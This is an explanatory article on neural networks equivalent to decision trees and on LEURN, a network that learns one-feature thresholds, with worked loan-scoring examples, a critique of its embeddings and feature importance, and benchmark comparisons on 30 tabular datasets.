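# Neural networks that decide by one-feature thresholds, and what the restriction costs in generalisation

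## Threshold tests, decision trees and why a neural network is equivalent to a tree

A decision tree predicts by running a case through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, where each answer selects the next test. A neural network predicts by multiplying and adding numbers through several layers, yet every network in a large class makes exactly the same predictions as some decision tree. Most of these trees are impossible to read because each test combines all the input columns and the number of branches is astronomical. Since the late 2010s, researchers have designed networks in which every decision compares one input column with one number, so that a person can follow the tests in the equivalent tree. It is less clear how this restriction affects accuracy on new cases, and it may not reduce accuracy at all.

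### Tests, boxes and new cases

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. It has a table of past loans, with a row for each borrower and columns for income, debt and whether the borrower repaid. Data in this form is called tabular data, and the input columns, here income and debt, are its features. With both in thousands of dollars, a small decision tree might first test whether income is above 40. If it is, the next test is whether debt is above 25. Otherwise, the next test is whether debt is above 10. The two answers lead to one of four endpoints, called leaves, and each leaf holds a prediction, such as the share of past borrowers there who repaid. An applicant with an income of 52 and a debt of 12 gets the prediction from the leaf for income above 40 and debt not above 25.

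Each test in this tree is a one-feature test, which compares a single feature with a threshold. Papers also call these tests univariate, or axis-aligned, because on a chart of income against debt the border between yes and no runs parallel to an axis. Applicants with the same results on all tests form a cell, and with one-feature tests a cell is always a box. A multi-feature test compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, for example "income minus twice the debt is above 10". Papers call these tests multivariate or oblique. Their borders slant, so the cells have slanted sides.

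If repayment depends on income minus twice the debt, the right border is slanted, and a single test that combines both features can capture it. A tree of one-feature tests has to approximate the slope with a staircase of boxes, and each extra box leaves fewer past loans per box to learn from. If repayment instead drops sharply once debt passes 25, whatever the income, a box fits better, and allowing slanted borders mostly adds ways to be wrong. The aim in both cases is generalisation, meaning how well a model that learned from one sample predicts new cases from the same source. A tree with a separate leaf for every past borrower would be right about all the old loans but could still be useless for new applicants.

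### How on and off states become branches

In an ordinary neural network (a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron), each unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

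Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, starts from the fact that a ReLU only ever multiplies its sum by 1 (on) or by 0 (off). Fix the state of every unit, and what remains is plain multiplication and addition. A made-up loan network with three hidden units shows what follows. Units A and B form the first layer and see the two features directly:

- A's sum is income − 2 × debt − 10.
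- B's sum is 3 × debt − income.

Unit C, in the second layer, sees only what A and B put out, and its sum is (output of A) − 2 × (output of B) − 4. Substituting the states of A and B turns C's sum into a formula in income and debt:

| A | B | C's sum, in terms of the input | Can C be on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −4 | never |
| on | off | income − 2 × debt − 14 | for some applicants |
| off | on | 2 × income − 6 × debt − 4 | never, because B is on only if income is below 3 × debt |
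| on | on | 3 × income − 8 × debt − 14 | for some applicants |

The table is a decision tree when read from left to right. The root tests whether income minus twice the debt is above 10, which determines A, and the next level determines B. At the third level, the test for C depends on the branch, because the earlier answers determine which weights apply to the applicant's income and debt. Every path ends in a fixed linear formula for the network's output. The tree has eight leaves, but applicants can reach only six of them.

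The general case is the same substitution in matrix form. Let W₀ and W₁ be the weights of the first two layers, x the input, and a the list of ones and zeros that records which first-layer units are on. Then

W₁ᵀ ReLU(W₀ᵀ x) = (W₁ ⊙ a)ᵀ W₀ᵀ x,

where ⊙ multiplies the weights leaving each unit by that unit's 1 or 0. The right-hand side is one matrix applied straight to the original input, the effective weights of the second layer. Repeating the step gives effective weights for every later layer, and they depend only on the states of earlier layers. Aytekin drops the added constants from the notation, since an extra input that always equals 1 does their work.

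Each hidden unit adds one level of branching, so a network with d hidden ReLU units has an equivalent tree with 2^d leaves. A first layer of 64 units gives about 18 billion billion branches. If the activation function has k straight pieces, the count is k^d. For a smooth activation function, Aytekin lets the number of pieces go to infinity, which makes the tree infinitely wide after a single unit. The paper's claim to cover any activation function therefore holds only if infinitely wide trees are allowed, and its useful result is limited to functions made of straight pieces.

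Aytekin's result is sound, and others have found it too. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) had already given an algorithm that converts a ReLU network into a tree with multi-feature tests, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proved that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree. Each leaf of a network's tree holds a linear formula rather than a single number, as in the bank's tree. If the network chooses among classes, each leaf therefore needs further tests to find the class with the highest score. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues add these tests in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (2023).

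### Sixteen leaves that shrink to five

Aytekin converted a small network with one input, x, and two hidden layers of two units each into a tree. The network was trained to output x squared on 5,000 evenly spaced points between −2.5 and 2.5. Its units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply a negative sum by 0.3 instead of 0. Each unit still has two states, so the four hidden units give a tree with 16 leaves.

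With a single input, every test compares x with a number. The first layer tests "x below −1.16" and then "x below 0.32". The third test belongs to the same unit throughout the tree, but its threshold is 1, 0.54, 0.52 or 0.39 depending on the first two results. The fourth unit's threshold varies in the same way, between −0.7 and 0.11.

Most of the 16 paths contradict themselves. If x is below −1.16, it is certainly below 0.32, and the later thresholds on that side (0.39 and −0.38) settle nothing new either, so eight leaves collapse into one. If x is at least 0.32, the fourth test, "x below −0.1", can only fail. If x lies between −1.16 and 0.32, the third test, "x above 0.54", can only fail. Two leaves survive in each of these ranges, which makes five in all:

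| Range of x | Output of the network |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

Apart from rounding, the table describes the network completely, as few explanations of a neural network do. It also shows the network's errors. The five pieces lack the true curve's symmetry around zero. The network's lowest output is about −0.23, at x = 0.11, although no square is negative. The outer pieces continue indefinitely as straight lines, so at x = 5 the network gives about 14.5 instead of 25.

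### Mixed features and multiplying leaves

The squaring network is readable because it has only one feature and four hidden units, and neither is typical. Aytekin's next network, which separates two interlocking crescents of points, has two features, x and y. The first test in its tree is whether −0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95 is above zero, which can still be drawn as a line on the plane. For loan applications with twenty columns, the corresponding test would use a weighted sum of all twenty, including income, age and postcode indicators, and that sum has no obvious name. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) saves memory by building only the branches that training data reach, but its trees still need multi-feature tests to represent the network.

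The number of leaves is the other obstacle, though 2 to the power d overstates it. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with two inputs and six hidden units. Its full tree has 64 leaves, but only seven combinations of on and off units can occur. Several of these lead to the same formula, so the function has just three linear pieces. Chang and colleagues proved more generally that if the number of inputs and the number of layers stay fixed, a tree without its impossible branches grows only polynomially as the hidden layers get wider. Their controllers had two or four inputs, and every conversion finished within a minute. But the exponent in their bound is the number of inputs times the number of layers, so the guarantee is of little use for a table with twenty columns. Stargalla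 and colleagues also showed that counting a network's linear pieces exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

The two obstacles are connected, because removing impossible branches is far simpler when tests do not mix features. On a path of one-feature tests, one only has to track the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit so far for each feature. If debt is already above 25, comparing two numbers is enough to show that the test "debt above 10" is redundant. Multi-feature tests can be redundant in ways that comparing them two at a time does not detect. If a path has established that income exceeds debt and that debt exceeds savings, the test "income exceeds savings" has only one possible answer, but neither earlier test implies it alone. In general, one has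 to check whether any input satisfies every inequality on the path.

For multi-feature tests, each such check is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem with fast solvers. Chang and colleagues solve one at every candidate branch. *LEURN* (Aytekin, 2023), the paper that introduced a network computing its own one-feature thresholds, calls the check very difficult, which is too strong for a computer. The check is much harder for a person working from the tree on paper.

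### Hard tests, soft tests and a gradient of zero

One-feature tests are convenient, but a network that contains them is hard to train in the usual way. Networks learn by gradient descent, in which a program computes how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, a measure of error on the training data, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the parameter is the threshold in "debt above 25". Moving it to 25.001 changes no prediction unless some borrower's debt falls in the gap, so the computed effect is zero and the program leaves the threshold where it is. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) state the general problem in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, which is that the derivative of a hard step is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold. ReLU units avoid this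 problem because an active unit outputs its sum, which varies smoothly with the weights.

One way out is to soften the test. A hard test sends an input down one branch only. A soft test divides it between the branches by weights, usually with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With a sigmoid of slope parameter 1, an applicant whose debt is 25.5 goes 62% to the "above 25" branch and 38% to the other. The prediction is then the weighted average over the leaves, and it changes smoothly as the threshold moves. The price is the path. In a soft tree ten levels deep, all 1,024 leaves contribute something to every prediction, and no short list of answers explains the result. (The label "soft decision tree" is not a reliable guide. Chang and colleagues use it for trees that compute a sigmoid at each node, compare it with 0.5 and follow one branch, which is a hard test by another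 route.)

The other way is to keep the hard test and replace its gradient with a substitute. Bengio and colleagues named this the straight-through estimator and credited it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The network predicts with the hard step, but when the training program works backwards to compute gradients, it treats the step as the identity function, which passes its input on unchanged. For the debt test, it treats the output as debt minus threshold, so if a smaller output would have reduced the error on some applicant, training raises the threshold slightly. A variant treats the step as a sigmoid instead, so that cases far from the threshold have little influence.

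The resulting gradient is wrong, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged. It has the right sign with a single layer of such units, but with several layers even the sign isn't guaranteed. Training with it still worked in their small experiment on handwritten digits, where hard on-off units switched parts of a network on and off. The plain identity version had a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for an estimator that is correct on average and 1.60% for a network with ReLU gates. The sigmoid variant did worse than the identity version.

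Later papers use the term "straight-through estimator" in two ways. As *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out, some mean the crude replacement and others a more principled estimator for units that switch on at random. *Beyond Discreteness* (2025) gave the first analysis of how much data the method needs, for a two-layer network with two-valued weights and random bell-curve inputs. In that setting, the average of the training steps converges to the best solution with a number of samples proportional to the square of the number of inputs. The setting is much simpler than a deep network of thresholds trained on a bank's loan table. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) observes that earlier theory mostly studied whether training converges, and not how much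 the result would change if one training example were different, which is the property that bears on generalisation.

### Trees into networks, and networks into trees

Early work converted decision trees into neural networks, rather than the reverse. In 1990, Sethi's entropy nets did this for a finished tree, using step-function units for the tests and logic-gate units to combine the answers. According to Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, such methods were meant to use the good training procedures that already existed for trees, when training networks by gradients was not yet practical.

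Lee and Jaakkola wanted to do the reverse and train trees with the tools of deep learning. A ReLU network is linear within each cell, so its slopes with respect to the inputs are constant there. Their locally constant networks feed these slopes, instead of the ReLU outputs, into the final prediction. The prediction is therefore constant within a cell, as it is within a leaf of an ordinary decision tree. They proved that these networks can represent the same functions as trees with multi-feature tests. A network with M hidden units, one per layer, represents a tree with 2^M leaves. To train the networks, Lee and Jaakkola started with a smooth version of the ReLU and gradually sharpened it until the tests were hard. On their largest dataset, training failed without this gradual sharpening.

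Trees that mix features in each test did better than a standard one-feature tree on that dataset, which has 41,127 molecules labelled for activity against HIV. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, the one-feature tree scored 0.544, two older methods for multi-feature trees scored 0.627 and 0.636, and the locally constant network scored 0.728. But on another of the molecular datasets, one of the older multi-feature methods did worse than the one-feature tree, 0.545 against 0.652. And on the HIV data a random forest, which combines many one-feature trees, beat every individual tree with 0.796. Lee and Jaakkola attribute their network's success largely to sharing weights between tests. All 2^M − 1 tests in the tree derive from M sets of weights, so the tree cannot adapt each test to the few examples that reach it. On this account, the rapid growth in the number of leaves,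 which makes the tree unreadable as a whole, is part of what helps it generalise.

Aytekin makes a similar suggestion in the LEURN paper and uses it to explain why tree-based methods tend to beat neural networks on tabular data. Aytekin reasons that the trees inside neural networks differ from ordinary decision trees only in mixing features and having many more branches, so one of these two differences must explain the gap. "Only" is an exaggeration, since ordinary trees also have constants in their leaves, learn one split at a time and are usually combined in ensembles. Still, the inference suggests a way to test whether a network can stop mixing features without losing accuracy on new data. Researchers can build networks that keep the shared weights and the many branches but test one feature at a time, and compare their predictions with those of the alternatives.

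## LEURN: a network that computes its own one-feature thresholds

Aytekin's LEURN (Learning Explainable Univariate Rules with Neural Networks) is a neural network that tests each feature once in every layer. The first layer's thresholds are the same for every applicant. In later layers, the network calculates each threshold from the results of all earlier tests. The result of an applicant's income test can therefore change the debt threshold in the next layer, but the debt test still compares only debt with that threshold.

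### Three equations and an output layer

For an input x with n features, Aytekin defines layer i by three equations:

sᵢ = qtanh(BN(x) + τᵢ)

eᵢ = sᵢ ⊙ tanh(τᵢ)

τᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢᵀ e₀:ᵢ + βᵢ

BN stands for batch normalisation, which subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so 0 is an average value and 1 is one standard deviation above average. It often also learns a scale and shift for each feature, which the examples below leave out. The list τᵢ holds one number per feature. For each feature, BN(x) + τᵢ is positive exactly when the normalised value exceeds −τᵢ, so the threshold is −τᵢ.

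The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and qtanh quantises it to k levels. With k = 2, qtanh is a hard test that outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if not. A larger k gives several boundaries around −τᵢ. For example, if the levels are −1, 0 and 1 and qtanh rounds to the nearest, the boundaries lie about 0.55 standard deviations on either side of −τᵢ. The network learns only τᵢ, so these boundaries move together.

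The second equation multiplies each answer by the tanh of its τ, and Aytekin calls the result an embedding. The third equation joins the embeddings of all layers so far into one list, e₀:ᵢ, and computes each feature's next τ as a weighted sum of that list plus a constant from βᵢ. After the last layer of tests, a weighted sum of all the embeddings gives the output. A sigmoid turns it into a probability for yes-or-no questions, a similar function, softmax, does so for several classes, and for numerical predictions the sum itself is the prediction.

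A debt test remains a test on debt alone because x enters only in the first equation, where each feature is compared only with its own threshold. The other features influence that threshold only through hard answers, which don't change while the applicant stays in the same cell, so the earlier answers fix the next debt threshold. With an ordinary smooth tanh, every small change in income would shift the debt threshold a little, so the test would be "debt above a limit that varies with income", which involves two features. Because the hard answers are constant within a cell, LEURN also gives one constant prediction per cell, like the bank's tree and unlike a ReLU network.

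When k is high, the staircase has many levels and comes close to the smooth curve. Thresholds then shift with almost every change in income, and the boxes become small enough to trace a slanted border. Aytekin presents k as a way to choose between tree-like behaviour (low k) and behaviour closer to an ordinary network's (high k). The equivalent tree is exact for any finite k, and each of its tests uses only one feature.

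The code that Aytekin published in March 2024 trains the network with a straight-through gradient, which replaces the step with a smooth tanh when computing the gradient. The gradient passes through at full strength for a case exactly at the threshold, where the sum is zero, at about 71% when the sum is 0.6 away from zero, and at about 1% when it is 3 away. The code can also blend the step's output with the tanh's, but by default it uses only the step's.

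Every hidden layer outputs exactly n thresholds, so nobody has to choose its width. The remaining choices are the number of layers of tests (here d), the number of regions (here k), and the dropout rate, which is the share of embeddings that training switches off at random to reduce overfitting. Aytekin's own counting is less consistent. The paper defines k as the number of regions but includes k = 1 among its settings, and Deepcause's *Official Repository for LEURN* describes a network with two-way answers as k = 1.

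### One applicant, worked by hand

This example uses a LEURN with two features, two layers of tests, k = 2 and made-up weights. Among past borrowers, income averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20, and debt averages 20 with a standard deviation of 10, all in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 has the normalised values x = (0.5, −1.0).

The first layer has τ₀ = (−0.2, 0.4). Its thresholds are therefore 0.2 and −0.4, which in money means "income above 44" and "debt above 16". Adding x and τ₀ gives (0.3, −0.6), so s₀ = (+1, −1), a yes on income and a no on debt. Since tanh(−0.2) is −0.197 and tanh(0.4) is 0.380,

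e₀ = (−0.197, −0.380).

Let β₀ be zero, and let the weights be (1, −1) for the next income threshold and (0.5, −3) for the next debt threshold. Then

τ₁ for income = 1 × (−0.197) − 1 × (−0.380) = 0.183

τ₁ for debt = 0.5 × (−0.197) − 3 × (−0.380) = 1.041

With the signs reversed, the new tests are "income above −0.183" and "debt above −1.041", or 36.3 and 9.6 in thousands of dollars. The income test is redundant because this applicant's income is already known to exceed 44. The debt test is true for this applicant, which narrows the normalised debt to between −1.041 and −0.4, or between 9.6 and 16 thousand dollars.

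One can also trace how the network arrived at the threshold of 9.6. Without any embeddings, the threshold would be the average debt, 20. The answer on income raised it by 1.0, and the answer on debt lowered it by 11.4. A standard decision tree stores only the final value of each threshold, so its thresholds can't be broken down this way.

Applicants with other answers in the first layer meet other thresholds in the second:

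| Income above 44? | Debt above 16? | Next income threshold | Next debt threshold | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 51.5 | 32.4 | 4 |
| yes | no | 36.3 (redundant) | 9.6 | 2 |
| no | yes | 43.7 | 30.4 | 4 |
| no | no | 28.5 | 7.6 | 4 |

Four yes-or-no tests allow 16 combinations of answers, and 14 of them can occur.

For the output, the applicant's second-layer answers are both yes, so e₁ = (tanh 0.183, tanh 1.041) = (0.181, 0.778). Suppose the final weights are −3, −2, 1 and −1 and the final constant is −0.3. Each test then adds its embedding times its weight:

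| Test | Answer | Embedding | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income above 44 | yes | −0.197 | −3 | +0.59 |
| debt above 16 | no | −0.380 | −2 | +0.76 |
| income above 36.3 | yes | 0.181 | 1 | +0.18 |
| debt above 9.6 | yes | 0.778 | −1 | −0.78 |

The contributions add up to 0.75. With the constant the total is 0.45, which the sigmoid turns into a 61% probability of repayment.

### What an embedding records

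Aytekin's claim that the embedding "jointly encodes" the threshold and the answer to it cannot be right for a single embedding, because reversing the signs of both s and τ leaves s × tanh(τ) unchanged.

The clash occurs in the small loan network. On the branch with high income and low debt, the second income threshold is 36.3. On the branch with low income and high debt, it is 43.7, which is as far above the average as 36.3 is below it. An applicant on the first branch whose income is above 36.3 gets the embedding 0.181. An applicant on the second branch whose income is not above 43.7 gets −1 × tanh(−0.183), which is also 0.181. The output layer adds 0.18 for both, although the two conditions on income are nearly opposite.

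The number is positive if the applicant's value and the average lie on the same side of the threshold, and negative if the threshold separates them. Its size grows with the threshold's distance from the average, so a threshold exactly at the average gives zero for every applicant. Later thresholds and the output cannot use such a test, even if it divides the borrowers in half. If repayment changes at the average income, LEURN has to place the threshold slightly away from the average and compensate with a large weight. At a distance of 0.01 standard deviations, a contribution of 1 requires a weight of about 100.

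The claim does hold for the complete list of embeddings, apart from zeros. The first-layer thresholds are fixed and known, so e₀ gives the first answers. Those answers determine τ₁, and dividing e₁ by tanh(τ₁) gives the second set of answers. The same steps recover the answers in each later layer. But no layer of LEURN does this decoding. Each takes a weighted sum, so a value of 0.181 has the same effect whatever produced it.

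The factor tanh(τ) does help training in one way. It makes the embedding change smoothly with τ, so each threshold gets a true gradient alongside the substitute one. But τ sets both where the test falls and how strongly its answer counts, and the true gradient concerns only how strongly the answer counts. It carries no information about which borrowers belong on which side of the threshold.

In the 2024 code, Aytekin dropped the factor. The embedding is now just the answer, +1 or −1, which removes the ambiguity and means that a threshold of zero causes no problem. The code starts every first-layer threshold at zero, which under the published formula would make all the first embeddings zero. Deepcause reports that the simpler version performs no worse, but gives no figures. If that is right, the joint encoding was not essential to LEURN's accuracy.

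Aytekin's later code also changes where zero falls, by scaling each numerical feature to run from −1 at its minimum to 1 at its maximum, so zero is now the middle of the range. If incomes run from 10 to 1,010, the first income test starts with a threshold of 510, far above almost every borrower's income, and training has to lower it.

### Reading one path

With n features and k regions, a layer has up to kⁿ combinations of answers, and d layers have up to k^(nd). For 14 features and two layers, the limit is 2²⁸, or about 268 million cells, at k = 2, and 10²⁸ at k = 10. The limit is this high because later thresholds depend on earlier answers. Two fixed thresholds per feature would cut each feature into three intervals and produce only 3¹⁴ cells, about 4.8 million. The whole tree is too large to read, but at k = 2 one applicant's path through it is a list of at most 28 yes-or-no tests, and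 usually fewer once redundant tests are removed.

When a new threshold falls outside the limits already set for its feature, Aytekin's procedure deletes the test and adds its contribution to the earlier test that set the limit. It also skips the calculation that produced the threshold. Finally, it divides the output layer's constant equally among the tests that remain. For the applicant above, the explanation shrinks to three lines:

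| What the path establishes | Contribution |
|---|---|
| income above 44 | 0.59 + 0.18 − 0.10 = +0.67 |
| debt not above 16 | 0.76 − 0.10 = +0.66 |
| debt above 9.6 | −0.78 − 0.10 = −0.88 |

The total is still 0.45, so the prediction has not changed. Aytekin calls such contributions exact, which is correct for the total, but how the total is divided among the tests is partly a matter of convention. The 0.18 from the deleted test now counts towards income, but its size came from a threshold the network had calculated from the answers on both income and debt. The mathematics doesn't require an equal split of the constant either.

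A contribution also does not measure the effect of a feature. For this applicant, the two debt tests contribute 0.76 and −0.78 before the constant is shared out, so they nearly cancel. Yet raising the debt from 10 to 25 would lower the predicted probability of repayment from 61% to 31%, because a different answer in the first layer changes the thresholds in the second, and with them the remaining contributions.

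This weakens the measure of feature importance in the LEURN paper, which adds up a feature's contributions in the output layer and then takes the absolute value of the sum. For this applicant, it gives 0.77 for income and 0.02 for debt. The paper averages over the training set to get a global figure, but contributions with opposite signs can still cancel. The later code avoids this by adding up the absolute values of the output weights instead, which gives 4 for income and 3 for debt. This sum still ignores the influence a feature has by moving other features' thresholds, for which the code has a separate table.

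The later code can also measure a feature's effect directly. It holds all other features fixed, moves that feature through every interval in which the prediction might differ, and averages the changes in the output. Deepcause calls the results average causal effects, but they are effects on the network's output and don't show whether a higher income would make this borrower more likely to repay.

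LEURN selects features through its weights. Every layer tests every feature against a threshold, but if all the weights leaving a feature's embedding are zero, the test result affects nothing computed later, and a reader can ignore the feature in that layer. Aytekin would treat weights close to zero the same way. But the equations do not push weights to exactly zero, so someone has to choose a cut-off, and removing a small weight changes the network slightly. A feature with no weight in the output layer can also still matter by shifting the thresholds of other features.

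For columns of categories, such as occupation, the later code represents each category by a short list of learned numbers and tests each number separately. In a column with 40 occupations, for example, each occupation is represented by five numbers. Each test still concerns a single column, but readers can't interpret a test such as "third occupation number above 0.2", so the explanation lists the occupations that fall inside the box instead.

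Aytekin accepts that listing the tests on a path and their contributions does not explain why a given answer should count for or against a prediction. Aytekin recommends LEURN as an aid to experts who can judge whether its tests make sense.

### Drawing new cases from a box

Because every cell is a box, one can generate new applicants that the network treats exactly like a given one by finding the lower and upper limits of each feature and drawing a random value between them, one feature at a time. For the applicant above, income can be anything over 44 and debt anything between 9.6 and 16, so an applicant with an income of 90 and a debt of 12 gets the same 61%. In a slanted cell, the permitted range of one feature depends on the values of the others, so independent draws would often fall outside the cell.

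Many boxes are open on one side, as this one is for income. The later code closes them at the lowest or highest value in the training data. It can also start without an applicant, picking answers at random, layer by layer, except where the limits so far leave only one possible answer.

Aytekin describes this as using LEURN generatively. It is a sound way to inspect the network but a poor way to imitate real borrowers. The draws within a box ignore any link between income and debt, and for numerical features the random path is equally likely to follow yes or no, regardless of how many borrowers gave each answer. With 50,000 past loans and 268 million boxes, more than 99.9% of the boxes contain no borrower, so a random path will often end in an empty one.

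### Shared weights and empty boxes

Many branches receive no training examples, but new applicants can still land in them. LEURN can supply thresholds there because it computes them from weights learned on other branches. Aytekin argues that this sharing helps on new data and notes that ordinary networks have the same property.

With 14 features and k = 2, the first layer has 16,384 combinations of answers. A tree that learned the next 14 thresholds separately for each combination would need 229,376 numbers. LEURN computes them all from 196 weights and 14 constants, which are fitted using all the past loans.

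The small network can compute a threshold for a combination absent from its training data. Suppose no past borrower had both an income above 44 and a debt above 16. The other three rows of the branch table can still determine the missing one. Among applicants with low debt, a high income raises the next debt threshold from 7.6 to 9.6. Adding the same 2.0 to 30.4, the threshold for low income and high debt, gives 32.4 for high income and high debt. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm would stop at that branch because there would be no borrowers in it to split.

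The threshold of 32.4 may not be a good one, because it rests on the assumption that income shifts the debt threshold by the same amount at every level of debt. If borrowers with both high incomes and high debts don't fit that pattern, the threshold is wrong, and there are no past loans in that branch to correct it. In the published version, the assumption holds strictly only for the second layer, because tanh(τ) makes the relationship nonlinear in later layers. The later code uses bare answers, so every threshold in every layer is a plain sum of effects from earlier answers.

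*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) attributes the good generalisation of deep networks to distributed representations, in which many units together describe each input and each unit helps describe many inputs. LEURN's embeddings fit that description, since each answer feeds into every later threshold instead of serving a single branch. Lee and Jaakkola had already relied on sharing in trees with multi-feature tests. Their construction for reproducing an arbitrary tree of depth T, however, gives up sharing and uses a separate unit for each of the 2^T − 1 tests, which suggests that a small network with shared weights cannot arrange its many leaves freely.

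The LEURN paper refers to *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* for the link between sharing and generalisation, but Aytekin did not test generalisation in that paper. He warned that unbounded cells may extrapolate badly, and suggested that some applications could treat inputs in cells without training data as invalid. In a LEURN model with 268 million boxes, that rule could reject a large share of ordinary applicants.

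The LEURN paper offers a milder safeguard, a confidence score. It compares a new case's embeddings with those of every training case and reports the highest similarity, which is 1 if the new case shares a box with a training case. An applicant in an empty box normally scores lower. But the score has the same weakness as the embeddings. A different answer at the first income test changes the embedding by 0.39, while a different answer at the first debt test changes it by 0.76, only because the debt threshold is further from its average. A new applicant can therefore differ from all past borrowers on a test whose threshold is near the average and still score close to 1, even if that test has a large weight in the prediction.

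The available evidence for this argument is LEURN's overall accuracy on 30 tabular datasets. Aytekin did not compare LEURN with a version whose branches learn their own thresholds, which would have tested the argument directly.

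## How well LEURN predicts and what its tests show

Aytekin first tested LEURN on an artificial problem with two features, where the network's borders can be plotted, and then on 30 tables of real data. The artificial problem was the half-moon dataset, two interlocking crescents of points, which also appeared in the earlier conversion of an ordinary network into a tree. Each network learned from 10,000 points. Another 1,000 points were used both to choose which stage of each training run to keep and to measure accuracy, so the figures slightly overstate accuracy on new points.

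### Crescents, rotations and noise

Aytekin used the half-moon experiments to check whether k, the number of regions per test, controls how much LEURN behaves like a decision tree or an ordinary network. The experiments are based on three differences that Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux described in 2022: networks produce smoother borders, useless features affect trees less, and trees do worse after the data is rotated, which replaces each column with a mixture of the original columns.

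The first experiment compared k = 2, 5, 10 and 20 at a depth of 2, which means three layers of tests because depth here leaves out the first layer. The border between the crescents became smoother as k grew, which Aytekin calls trivially evident.

In the second experiment, Aytekin rotated the crescents by 0, 11.25, 22.5 and 45 degrees and averaged ten training runs for each k. Aytekin set the depth to only 1 to make the task hard.

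| k | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across rotations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.79 | 3.22 |
| 5 | 98.44 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 98.76 | 1.64 |
| 20 | 99.01 | 1.26 |

The error falls from 3.21% to 0.99%, mostly between k = 2 and k = 5. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the large spread at k = 2 means that at least one result there was below 95%.

The higher scores, which Aytekin takes as a sign of network-like behaviour, can be explained more simply by the number of boxes. An ordinary network can undo a rotation because its first layer mixes features, but LEURN cannot do this at any k. However, a LEURN network of depth 1 has at most 16 boxes when k = 2 and up to 160,000 when k = 20, which is enough to trace a border at any angle. Small boxes do little harm when there are 10,000 points and only two features, but nearly all of them would be empty on a table with 500 rows and 50 columns. Aytekin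 also gives no separate accuracy for the unrotated crescents, so we cannot tell how much of the harm comes from rotation and how much from having few boxes.

The third experiment used a depth of 3, at which every version had already classified the validation points perfectly. Aytekin added ten columns of random numbers, and every version still scored 100%. So LEURN can find two informative columns among twelve, at least with this much data. But because all the scores were perfect, the experiment can't show any difference between k = 2 and k = 20, and without an ordinary network for comparison, it can't show whether one-feature tests were responsible for the result.

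The noise features kept some importance. In a version with k = 2 and a depth of 2, each real feature was at least 4.34 times as important as any noise feature, measured by adding up contributions in the output layer. At that ratio, the ten noise features together could still outweigh the two real ones.

Aytekin also prints the tests for a single point in a half-moon network with k = 2 and a depth of 2. The first layer compares x with 1.018 and y with 0.498. The next layer compares them with 0.181 and −0.490, and the last adds a test of x against −0.998. Removing the redundant tests leaves x between −0.998 and 0.181 and y below −0.490.

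The last threshold, −0.998, is the sum of −0.009 from the answer on x and −0.989 from the answer on y, so where the network cuts x next depends almost entirely on y. The two parts are terms in a sum, not rules, and the network never compares x with −0.009. Aytekin nevertheless describes each part as a threshold that would have been enough to classify the point by itself, and a user of LEURN could easily make the same mistake.

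### Thirty real tables

The real data came from an existing benchmark of 30 tables from OpenML, a public repository. *SAINT*, by Somepalli, Goldblum and colleagues, had introduced a neural network of that name and compared it with other methods on these tables. The network mixes features freely and also compares each row with other rows. Ten tables require a yes-or-no prediction, ten a choice among several classes and ten a number. They have between 452 and 581,012 rows and between 6 and 1,777 columns.

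Aytekin chose LEURN's settings separately for each table. The search started from the most restrained network, with k = 1 and a dropout rate of 0.9. It increased the depth through 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, then increased k through 1, 2, 5 and 10, then lowered the dropout rate, ending each step when the results stopped improving. Aytekin trained the network five times at each setting. With the chosen settings, he then trained it 20 times on new random splits into training, validation and test rows, and averaged the 20 test scores. He had probably already used many of these test rows to choose the settings, but the advantage should be small because there were only three settings to choose.

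Aytekin copied the scores of all the other methods from Somepalli and colleagues. For tables with a yes-or-no outcome, the score is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one. CatBoost, in the table below, is a boosting method. It adds trees with one-feature tests one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it.

| Method | Mixes features in a test? | Yes-or-no tables: mean AUC | Several classes: mean accuracy | LEURN better / worse, out of 30 |
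|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEURN | no | 0.850 | 0.769 | – |
| Ordinary network | yes | 0.820 | 0.737 | 22 / 6 |
| CatBoost | no | 0.860 | 0.763 | 10 / 19 |
| SAINT | yes | 0.859 | 0.779 | 5 / 25 |

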